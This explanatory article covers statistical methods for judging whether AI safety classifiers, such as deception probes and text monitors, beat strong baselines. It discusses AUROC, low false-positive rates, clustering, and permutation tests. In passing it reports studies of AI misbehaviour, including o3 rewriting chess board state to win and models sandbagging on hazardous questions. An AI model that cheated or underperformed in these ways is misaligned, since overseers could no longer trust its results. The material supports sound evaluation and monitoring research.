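# Statistical tests for whether a classifier beats a strong baseline in AI safety evaluation

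## Classifiers, null hypotheses and p-values

In AI safety evaluation, a classifier is a program that sorts pieces of a model's behaviour into two groups. Researchers train classifiers to separate deceptive transcripts from honest ones, to detect when a language model has recognised that it is being tested, and to determine whether a document was in a model's training data. They often report that a classifier does "significantly better than chance", which means that a statistical test compared it only with guessing. Someone choosing a monitor for a deployed model usually needs a harder comparison, against a strong baseline. A strong baseline is the best available alternative that lacks the property claimed for the new classifier, given the same data and tuning effort. Both comparisons use the same few statistical concepts.

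### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A case is one labelled item in the evaluation set, such as a transcript marked deceptive or honest. Most classifiers give each case a numerical score rather than a yes or no. Someone then picks a threshold, and every case that scores above it is flagged. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) describes attempts to detect training data this way, using a continuous confidence score and a tunable threshold. Moving the threshold changes the decisions but not the scores, so the same classifier can flag few cases or many.

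Suppose an evaluation set contains 400 transcripts in 20 scenario families, each with 10 deceptive and 10 honest transcripts. One family might consist of variations on an agent that has failed to send an email and must now report to its user. Two classifiers label all 400 transcripts. The first is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer). The second is a text-only classifier, which uses only features of the text, such as word counts. At the thresholds their developers chose, the probe labels 332 transcripts correctly and the text-only classifier labels 320 correctly.

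Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, so the probe has an accuracy of 83% and the text-only classifier 80%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive cases that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest cases that it flags by mistake. Accuracy combines the two. A probe that flags 132 of the 200 deceptive transcripts and no honest ones gets 332 right, with a TPR of 66% and an FPR of zero. One that flags all 200 along with 68 honest ones also gets 332 right, but its FPR is 34%, which few operators would tolerate. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that accuracy can be high for a classifier that never finds the category of interest. If one transcript in a hundred is deceptive, a program that always answers "honest"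 is 99% accurate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half. The invented set contains 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the deceptive transcript scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

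A classifier with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the thresholds an operator could tolerate. Suppose 4 of the 200 honest transcripts score above every deceptive one, and the other 196 score below every deceptive one. The scores misorder 4 × 200 = 800 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch a deceptive transcript also flags those 4 honest ones, so the TPR is zero at every FPR below 2%. On a service with a million honest conversations a day, an FPR of 2% means 20,000 false alarms a day.

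Carlini and colleagues attribute the problem to the way the area under the ROC curve averages performance over all false positive rates, including rates too high to be useful. They tested a simple method that guesses an example was in the training data when the model's error on it is low. On a balanced set, the method was right 60% of the time, which is better than chance, but its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, low FPR.

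Deception probes show a similar gap. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in AI agents' reports to users about their work. It reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of one agent's run. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive trajectories (7 of 37). It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn and detections per trajectory, so these pairs are not points on an ordinary ROC curve, but detection still clearly depends on the threshold. Measuring detection at low false positive rates requires many negative cases. With 200 honest transcripts, the smallest FPR above zero is 0.5%, so the invented set could not support any claim about performance at 0.1%.

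### The test against chance

A null hypothesis is the statement an analyst tries to reject with a test. In the test against chance, it states that the probe is as likely to be wrong as right on each transcript, independently of the other transcripts. The analyst needs a null model, which is a procedure that generates data as they would look if the null hypothesis were true. Here the null model can be 400 tosses of a fair coin, with heads standing for a correct decision. The analyst also needs a test statistic, which is the number computed from the data and compared with its distribution under the null model. The obvious choice is the number of correct decisions.

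Four hundred tosses give 200 heads on average. Each toss has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variances of independent tosses add up, so the number of heads has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. About 95% of runs give between 180 and 220 heads. The probe's count of 332 is (332 − 200)/10 = 13.2 standard deviations above the average.

The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. For 332 or more heads in 400 tosses, it is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰, so coin-tossing is a poor explanation of the probe's performance. The binomial formula gives this p-value directly. When no formula exists, analysts estimate the p-value by simulating or reshuffling datasets.

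A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, reports that such mistakes persist even among people with advanced statistical training. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, including that nobody selected the result for its small p-value, and that a tiny p-value does not reveal which assumption failed. A tiny p-value could arise because the probe learned something about deception, or because some of the 400 transcripts were in its training data.

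Analysts fix a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The false rejection rate is how often this procedure rejects a true null hypothesis, and a valid test keeps that rate no higher than the cut-off. With 400 transcripts and a cut-off of 0.05, a one-sided test against chance rejects at 217 or more correct decisions. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular alternative holds. If a classifier's decisions are independent and each has a 55% chance of being correct, it reaches 217 about 64% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, it does so 99% of the time. A test of this size will therefore reject the null hypothesis for almost any classifier with a modest amount of skill, which is one reason chance is a poor baseline.

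The text-only classifier also passes the test against chance. Its 320 correct decisions are 12 standard deviations above 200, and its p-value is below 10⁻³⁰. The difference between 13.2 and 12 is not evidence for the probe, because the test against chance doesn't assess the probe's 12-case lead. The probe's p-value depends only on how its own score compares with coin flipping. It would have been the same if the text-only classifier had been right on 390 transcripts.

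### Simple and composite null hypotheses

The coin-tossing hypothesis is that the 400 decisions are independent and each is correct with probability 0.5. Statisticians call a null hypothesis simple if, like this one, it has no unknown parameters. A composite null hypothesis has at least one unknown parameter, so it covers a collection of null models, each of which may give a different p-value.

Sometimes this makes no practical difference. Suppose the null hypothesis is that each of the probe's decisions has at most a 50% chance of being correct. An analyst can compute the p-value for every chance from 0% to 50% and report the largest, which controls the false rejection rate whichever value is true. The largest p-value occurs at 50%, where a high count of correct decisions is most likely, so the result is the same as for the simple hypothesis that the chance is exactly 50%.

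The hypothesis that the probe and the text-only classifier are equally accurate in the long run does not specify their common accuracy or how often both go wrong on the same transcript. The overlap in their errors strongly affects how surprising a lead of 12 is. If their errors fall on different transcripts, luck alone will often put one of them 12 ahead, but if they agree on nearly every transcript, a lead of 12 would be surprising because there are few places where it could arise. To test for equal accuracy, the analyst can look for a calculation that doesn't depend on these unknowns, or estimate them from the evaluation data. Estimating them produces a fitted null, which is a parametric null model whose unknown parameters are estimated from the same data used for the test. Using the data twice in this way can distort the p-value.

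### Cases that come in families

The coin-tossing model treats the 400 transcripts as 400 separate pieces of evidence. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the evaluation is for. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns similar questions more widely. If the probe always gives the same transcript the same score, its accuracy on these 400 is exactly 83%, and the uncertainty is about whether it would do about as well on other transcripts.

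For that kind of claim, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats evaluation questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. If the draws are independent, the standard error of the probe's accuracy (the typical distance between the measured and true values) is √(0.83 × 0.17/400), or 1.9 percentage points. But the transcripts came in groups with similar scenarios, so they aren't independent. A probe that classifies one failed-email story correctly will probably classify the next one correctly too, so the second story adds less information than a transcript from an unfamiliar scenario.

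The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two cases from the same family are, in this example in whether the probe's decisions on them are correct. Suppose ρ = 0.1. If the probe is right on one transcript, the chance that it is right on another from the same family is about 85%. If it is wrong on the first, that chance is about 75%. Although small, the correlation applies to every pair of transcripts in the family, and there are many pairs.

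The adjustment follows from the variance of a sum. If a family has m independent cases, each with variance σ², their total has variance mσ². A correlation of ρ between cases adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, it equals 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives an effective sample size of 400/2.9, or about 138, which means the 400 transcripts estimate the probe's accuracy about as precisely as 138 independent ones would.

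The design effect multiplies standard errors by its square root, here 1.7, so the probe's standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.2 points. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, widens from 79–87% to 77–89%. With only 20 families, even the wider interval is slightly too narrow. In simulations of texts nested within individuals, Anglin found that intervals of this type are accurate only if the degrees of freedom are corrected as well as the sample size. Using 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of families, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.09.

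The probe still clearly beats chance when we account for correlation within families. The simple null hypothesis treats the answers as independent coin tosses, so it has no design effect. The design effect applies to the composite null hypothesis that the probe's accuracy averages 50% over all the families it might meet but varies from family to family. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the count rises from 10 to 17, and 332 is still 7.8 standard deviations above 200. A smaller effect, such as a lead of three percentage points, is less robust to this correction.

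In practice, ρ varies enormously between datasets. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations lie between 0.00 and 0.20, though the full range is very wide, so 0.1 is a plausible value for classrooms. Test items generated from a common template can be far more alike. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.896 across 30 language models. The design effect was about 40, which made the whole benchmark equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. Miller found that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on one reading-comprehension benchmark but by only 1.10 on another. If the invented families had a correlation of 0.9, the 400 transcripts would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones.

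Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to safety prompts built from templates and calls it a first-order approximation. The formula assumes families of equal size and a single correlation, which must be measured on whether the classifier's decisions are correct, not on the decisions themselves. For example, a classifier might respond only to the scenario, flagging every transcript in some families and none in the others. Its decisions within a family are identical, but because half of each family is deceptive, it gets exactly 10 of 20 right in every family, and its accuracy doesn't vary between families. Using the correlation of its decisions would therefore inflate the standard error when it should shrink.

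Clustering also affects comparisons between classifiers. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports an experiment in which four language models each answered 120 prompts five times. On the main outcome, the 2,400 answers had a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. Contrasts between groups of prompts also needed wider standard errors, but with the design effect computed within each group, because a pooled figure would count the difference between groups as clustering. Contrasts between models were more precise because of the clustering, since every model answered every prompt and the differences in difficulty between prompts cancelled out. The usual design effect would have widened the standard errors of these contrasts when they should have been narrowed. The probe and the text-only classifier are also tested on the same 20 families, so the effective sample size of 138 applies only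 to the accuracy of one classifier alone. For the difference in accuracy between the two, the relevant correlation is the within-family correlation of their case-by-case differences, which may be larger or smaller than 0.1.

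## Weak nulls and strong baselines

The text-only classifier also beats chance, so the fact that the probe does too is poor evidence that it uses any information in the activations that isn't also in the text.

A null hypothesis is weak for a given claim if some uninteresting explanation could make the null false even when the claim is also false. For example, chance performance is a weak null for the claim that a probe detects deception. If deceptive transcripts tend to be longer, a probe that responds only to length will beat chance without detecting deception. Chance is a reasonable null for the more modest claim that the model's activations are statistically related to the labels, if the probe is tested on a balanced set of unseen cases.

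A strong baseline gives a null hypothesis that is harder to reject, namely that the probe's long-run accuracy is no higher than the baseline's. If the text-only classifier's long-run accuracy were known to be exactly 80%, a probe with the same accuracy and independent decisions would get 332 or more transcripts right about 7% of the time. A count that rules out coin-tossing would therefore be only mildly surprising under this null. The 7% is only a rough guide, because the 80% is an estimate and both classifiers labelled the same transcripts.

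### From "beats chance" to "detects deception"

Concluding from a tiny p-value against chance that a probe detects deception requires at least four assumptions that the test doesn't check. The score must not come from the training procedure, the two groups of transcripts must differ only in deception, future cases must resemble these ones, and the labels must actually mark deception.

The training procedure matters because a flexible probe can fit almost any labelling of its training cases. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a probe that can represent any function may succeed because of its own expressive power rather than what the representation contains. Testing on unseen transcripts rules out ordinary memorisation as an explanation for success, but it doesn't help if developers put transcripts from the same scenario family in both the training and test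 sets.

The assumption that nothing else distinguishes the groups fails most obviously in the invented example, since a classifier based on wording gets 320 right. A result favours one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. A count of 332 is far more likely if the probe detects deception than if it guesses. But a probe that has learned which words deceptive transcripts tend to contain could easily reach 332 too, so the test against chance hardly helps to establish whether the probe detects deception or wording.

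Probes do pick up unintended features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that try to find a requested concept in a language model without using labels. When a dataset contained two concepts, most methods found the more prominent one, whichever the prompt asked for. In a dataset of political statements, the more prominent concept was political leaning, not truth. Unsupervised methods also did poorly at separating safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, even with balanced training data, partly because of features such as answer length. Labels protect a supervised probe from an unwanted feature only to the extent that the feature is unrelated to the labels.

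A relationship that holds in 20 scenario families may fail in the twenty-first. Confidence intervals that account for variation between families apply to other families of the same kind, but not to a deployment in which the model lies about different things or in a different style.

### Perfect behaviour as a null hypothesis

Training a deception probe requires labelling transcripts as deceptive or not, and those labels can also rest on a weak null. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that many studies of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, find only that models sometimes depart from perfectly aligned behaviour. The paper objects that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", because quirks in the inputs and randomness in the outputs produce lapses without malign intent.

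If a model makes an innocent false statement in 1% of its runs, the chance that it makes at least one in 400 runs is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%. A researcher whose null hypothesis is that the model never makes false statements will therefore almost certainly reject it and learn nothing about intent.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. They accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, since it tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may just be bad ones. They make a related point about an experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which models told to give wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics did worse than models told to answer correctly.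 This control rules out random error, but the models may simply have been following instructions, which is much less worrying.

The objection doesn't apply to every claim. If a developer says that a model never tampers with its environment, the appropriate null hypothesis is a rate of zero, and a single verified case refutes it. Some of the criticised research claims only that a behaviour can occur. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote a paper on deception about insider trading that describes its result as an existence proof. Even so, someone has to establish that the single case was deception and not a mistake. Classifiers raise the same problem. If the labels count every false statement as deceptive, a probe trained on them may detect error rather than deception. Comparing accuracy won't reveal this, because the probe and its baselines all use the same labels.

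### What each comparison rules out

The table lists the usual comparisons, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Compared with | How the alternative works | What a win rules out | What could still explain the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Tosses a coin for each case | Luck | An uneven mix of cases |
| The majority class | Always gives the commoner answer | A score that comes only from the mix of cases | Flaws in training or testing |
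| Shuffled labels | Repeats the training with the labels in random order | A score that the procedure produces without informative labels | Any real difference between the groups, including length |
| Random directions | Weights the activations at random | A difference so widespread that an untrained probe finds it | A prominent but irrelevant feature |
| Covariance-matched random directions | Favours the directions in which activations vary most | A difference that lies in the largest sources of variation | Subtler differences in wording |
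| A text-only classifier | Learns from word counts and similar features | Differences that those features capture | Meaning that word counts miss |
| An existing monitor that reads the text | Judges what the transcript says | Performance that operators already have | Better training labels or more tuning for the probe |

A majority-class baseline matters whenever the classes differ in size. On the trajectories that Zhang and colleagues used, a program that never flags anything would be right 89% of the time. On the invented set, which has equal classes, the same program would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

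Shuffling the training labels destroys only the link between activations and labels, leaving the activations, the type of probe and the fitting method unchanged. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced a similar method, the control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. If it scores nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, researchers have learned little about the representation.

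Canavan and colleagues use random directions as a baseline. They give the model each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", record the activations at the last token of each version, and centre the "yes" and "no" activations separately. A probe scores a claim by projecting the difference between its two activation vectors onto a direction. For the random probe, they draw this direction uniformly from the unit sphere. The random probe is untrained but shares the paired prompts, centring and choice of layer with the trained probes. If a trained probe can't beat it, these shared steps are enough to explain the trained probe's score.

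Random directions have the same average AUROC as guessing but a different spread. Reversing a direction reverses the ranking of the cases, which turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. A direction and its reverse are equally likely, so the average over all random directions is exactly 0.5. Individual directions can still have AUROCs far from 0.5 if the groups differ in a way that affects much of the activation vector.

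For example, suppose an activation vector has 1,001 components. One tracks transcript length and has a standard deviation of 30 within each group. The other 1,000 are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Deceptive transcripts are one standard deviation longer on average, and the groups don't otherwise differ. If scores are normally distributed, a direction's AUROC is Φ(D/(S√2)), where D is the gap between the group averages along that direction, S is the standard deviation within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that uses only length has D = S and an AUROC of Φ(0.71), or 0.76. A typical random direction gives the length component a weight of only about 0.02, but that component's scale is so large that the AUROC is still about 0.65, or 0.35 if the direction points the other way.

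A covariance-matched direction is drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then rescaled to unit norm. It tends to point towards whatever varies most in the activations. In this example, length dominates nearly every such direction, and the typical AUROC is 0.76 (or 0.24 if the sign is reversed), the same as for a pure length detector. The length-reading probe would therefore look ordinary compared with covariance-matched directions. It would outperform practically every uniformly random direction, so an analyst who compared it only with those might wrongly conclude that it had learned something subtle.

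For difference-of-means probes, a common type, shuffling labels produces nearly the same null model. The direction of such a probe is the average activation of the deceptive cases minus the average of the honest ones. With shuffled labels the two groups are random subsets, so the difference between their averages is approximately normal, with a covariance proportional to that of the activations. Linear discriminant analysis also multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance, so shuffling instead gives it directions that favour the components that vary least. The order of these rows in the table therefore depends on how the probe is fitted and on what the analyst measures.

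### Shuffled labels against random directions

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a case where shuffled labels were clearly the stricter test, though the experiment measured the effect of editing activations rather than classifier accuracy. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Each model then had to explain an answer that named the same option, and the explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

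A direction fitted to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B predicted which option the cue had named, explaining 95% of the variance on unseen questions. Erasing that direction changed the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation. The change was only about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, but in all three repetitions it was larger than the effect of erasing a covariance-matched random direction. If that had been the only control, the result would have counted as evidence that the explanation used the cue.

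Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels separately for each question and fitted the direction again. Erasing the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, while the rule fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit of that share to be below 50%. This null was probably harder to beat because the scrambled direction still combines real differences between activations under different cues. It no longer reflects which option was which, but it still points towards parts of the activations that respond to changes in the cue, which a covariance-matched direction may not do. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options occur together in the fitting data, so the match is imperfect and Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test.

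A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass against both null models on a different edit, which replaced the direction's contribution with the value it would have had under another cue. But the edits along the fitted direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled one and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched one, even though every direction had been scaled to the same length. The null models therefore failed to match the real intervention on edit size, which matters because a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever it represents.

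### How random is a random baseline?

Random baselines can also perform surprisingly well against much larger trained systems. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had one component fixed at random values or kept close to them. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and a dictionary of 73,728 features.

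The restricted versions scored close to the trained autoencoders on all three tests. The interpretability test measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description of a feature, which passages activate it. The restricted versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. On an editing task, which tests whether changing features alters one fact about a subject and leaves others alone, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

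Some of these baselines could still learn a lot, however. The near-match on interpretability comes from a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions start at random but may move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. Such a direction can be 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it, both of unit length. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activation components per token, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept. Training can raise that to about 0.6 by learning a suitable *u*. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder completely, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

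For sparse probing, the frozen encoder is also the fairest comparison. The probe uses the features' activations, which the encoder computes, so freezing only the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. At one sparsity setting, the trained autoencoder and the version with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. The trained autoencoder therefore beats guessing (0.50) by 20 points but random encoder directions by only 5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random features score well because a dictionary of tens of thousands of them will contain some that match a concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the evaluation metrics rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

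### Criteria for a strong baseline

Beating random weights doesn't show that a probe beats a competent alternative. For a fair comparison, the baseline should be trained on the same labels as the probe and tuned with as much effort. It should also have no access to the information that supposedly gives the probe its advantage. If the claim is that activations add information beyond the text, a text baseline can't use embeddings from the same model, because those are activations too. But it should receive all the text that the model received, including any system prompt. Otherwise, the probe might win because the model had text that the baseline lacked.

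*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) meets most of these conditions and reports that probes on internal states clearly beat a text baseline. The paper studies three existing safety classifiers, which are language models that label a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. For each classifier, Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on its activations to predict when its verdict would conflict with a written policy, using labels from a language-model judge. Their system reverses a verdict when it estimates that the verdict is less than 50% likely to be right. The text baseline used counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, with the same labels, data splits and threshold.

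Sandoval and Topcu measured the caught share, the proportion of wrongly passed unsafe items that the system recovers. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the text baseline caught between 6.6% and 55.8% of these items, and the probe on internal states caught between 29.1% and 80.6%. The smallest gap was 21.6 percentage points. They tuned the probe's regularisation but left the text baseline's at a default value, so the true gap may be smaller, though tuning would have to improve the baseline a lot to close it.

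Word counts weren't always the strongest alternative. A classifier's own confidence score needs no access to its activations, and Sandoval and Topcu also trained a version of their system on that score alone. For the classifier Beaver on one dataset, this version caught 69.9% of the missed items, more than text features caught for any combination of classifier and dataset, while the internal-state probe caught 80.6%. The smallest gap between internal states and confidence scores in any combination was 10.1 points. The share of missed items caught doesn't measure false alarms, however. For Beaver on the same dataset, correction with the internal-state probe increased the proportion of safe items blocked from 1.8% to 8.8%. On overall agreement with the policy, which counts both kinds of error, the confidence-score version came within 5.1 points of the internal-state version in all six combinations.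 Internal states still did better, but by less than the text comparison alone suggests.

The advantage also depends on what the probe has to predict. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small language models 784 factual questions and trained probes on the activations just before each answer began. Kazei compared every probe with the best of four baselines that used only features of the question, such as its words, its subject area or an annotator's estimate of its difficulty. One target was whether the question concerned events after the model's training data ended. On Qwen3-1.7B the probe was 98.2% accurate, 36 points above the majority-class baseline. It was only 3 points above a baseline using text features, which reached 95.2% because nearly all the questions about events after the cutoff named a year.

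The probe's lead was similarly small for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, at 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test folds. For predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe led the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. On another set of questions, its lead in predicting correctness was 24.9 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen. These leads are slightly overstated, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of only four baselines.

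Even the successful refusal probe appears to detect the model's next word rather than a general signal that the model lacks the answer. When Kazei converted the Qwen probe's direction into scores for possible next words, the ten highest-scoring words were all versions of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The activations did still provide information that the question's text features didn't.

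### A language model that reads the transcript

It is harder to say whether a large language model prompted to detect deceptive transcripts is a baseline for the probe or a rival detector with its own advantages.

A prompted model doesn't fit the criteria neatly. It may have been given none of the probe's training labels, which puts it at a disadvantage. It has also been trained on a great deal of human writing about lies, an advantage the probe's developers can't remove or match. Adding labelled examples to the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the same labels, makes access to labels more equal but leaves the difference in background knowledge. Tuning effort is also hard to equalise, because there is no obvious way to compare trying twenty prompts with trying twenty regularisation settings.

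When a different model reads the text, it has no access to the activations that the probe uses. But Canavan and colleagues include zero-shot prompting, in which the same model that supplies the activations answers the question directly, without examples. That model computes its answer from its own activations, so its performance doesn't show what can be done without them. A probe that beats it has extracted something that the model's direct answer doesn't express, which is interesting but isn't evidence that the text was insufficient.

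The phrase "information that isn't in the text" also needs care. A model's weights and the complete text it has processed, including the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, determine its activations, so the activations can't contain any further information about the label. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge this, writing that their probe "recovers no new information about the input". A defensible claim is that the probe uses a computation that a particular baseline, such as word counts or a specific monitor, doesn't reproduce.

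A separate language model is a suitable baseline for the claim that a probe reveals what a capable reader would miss, provided that it sees the full transcript and has had a fair chance to learn from the labels. A probe that loses to this baseline may still be detecting the monitored model's internal state, so the loss doesn't refute a claim about what the activations represent. An operator choosing a monitor is comparing the two systems as alternatives, so they don't need to have been trained on the same labels. The operator needs to know how each performs at a tolerable false positive rate and what it costs to run. A less accurate probe could still be worth using if it is much cheaper or catches deceptive transcripts that the language model misses.

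## Monte Carlo tests and label permutation

Null models such as shuffled labels and random directions often produce scores whose distribution has no convenient formula. An analyst can still get a p-value with a Monte Carlo test, by generating many datasets under the null model and ranking the real score among the simulated ones.

### Ranking the real score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a test statistic, such as the number of correct decisions, the AUROC or the TPR at a fixed FPR.
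2. Generate M datasets under the null model.
3. Compute the statistic on each simulated dataset in exactly the same way as on the real one.
4. Count the simulated values that are at least as large as the real value, call that number b, and report p = (1 + b)/(1 + M).

In the test against chance, each simulated dataset is a run of 400 coin tosses. In the test against random directions, each simulated score comes from an untrained probe, and the null hypothesis is that the trained probe's direction was drawn from the same distribution as the random ones.

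The formula depends on exchangeability. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset came from the same process as the simulated ones, so the joint distribution of the M + 1 values doesn't change when we reorder them. Without ties, the real value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and its place from the top is 1 + b. The p-value is at most k/(M + 1) exactly when the real value is among the top k, which has probability k/(M + 1). With M = 19, for example, the p-value is 0.05 only when the real value is the largest of the 20, which happens 5% of the time. Ties count towards b, so they can only raise the p-value.

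The added 1 counts the real dataset as one of the M + 1 datasets. Many analysts leave it out and report b/M, which is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a simulated value is at least as large as the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using b/M as the p-value usually makes the test reject too often. With M = 20 and a cut-off of 0.05, the test rejects when b is 0 or 1, meaning that the real value ranks first or second out of 21. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

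At a cut-off of 0.05, the problem almost disappears once M reaches a thousand or so. It remains at very strict cut-offs, because b/M is zero whenever the real value exceeds every simulated one, which has probability 1/(M + 1) under the null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 permutations. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them. In the same way, testing each of the 73,728 features in the sparse autoencoder dictionary described earlier for a link with deception would give about 74 such zeros. With the added 1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which an ordinary correction can handle.

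### How many simulations are enough?

The probe's 332 correct decisions are so far above 200 that no coin-tossing simulation would match them in any feasible number of runs. The p-value would therefore be the smallest possible, which is 0.001 with M = 999 simulations and 0.00001 with M = 99,999, and the difference would reflect only the number of simulations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it broadly misaligned, correctly states that a p-value of 10⁻⁴ is the resolution limit of a test with 10,000 permutations, not an estimate.

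Simulation error matters more near the cut-off. If the probability of a simulated value at least as large as the real one is 0.05, an estimate of that probability from 999 simulations has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/999), or about 0.007. Suppose an unlimited number of simulations would give a p-value of 0.045. An analyst who ran 999 simulations would get a p-value above 0.05 about a quarter of the time. With 9,999 simulations, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

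The test is valid despite this error because the ranking argument holds for any M. But two analysts with the same data may reach different verdicts, and a dishonest or careless one could rerun the simulation until the p-value fell below 0.05. Fixing M and the random seed in advance prevents that.

### Shuffling the labels

Label permutation applies the same procedure to classifiers. The analyst keeps each case's features fixed and randomly shuffles the labels among the cases. The null hypothesis is that labels and features are independent, or equivalently that the features of deceptive and honest transcripts have the same distribution.

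Checking whether a classifier beats chance is thus an indirect test of whether two groups differ at all. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) asked how much power this indirect test loses. They studied linear classifiers on two groups drawn from normal distributions with the same known covariance. As sample size and dimension grew, the accuracy test's power improved at the same rate as the best possible test's, but could be lower by a constant factor. A direct comparison may therefore be better for someone who has few transcripts and only wants to know whether the groups differ.

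An analyst can shuffle the labels either before or after training the probe. Shuffling only the test labels after training leaves the probe and its scores unchanged. The null hypothesis is then that this probe's scores are independent of the labels in the test set. This test takes little compute because it requires no training, but it is valid only if the test cases were not used to build the probe.

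If the probe flags 200 of the 400 invented transcripts, shuffled labels will agree with its decisions 200 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, just as coin tosses would. On a balanced set, label permutation is therefore little more than another test against chance, and it doesn't test the 12-case lead. Permutation is better than a coin-toss test when the classes are unequal, because a program that always answers "honest" gets the same accuracy under every shuffle, so its p-value is 1 no matter how common honest transcripts are.

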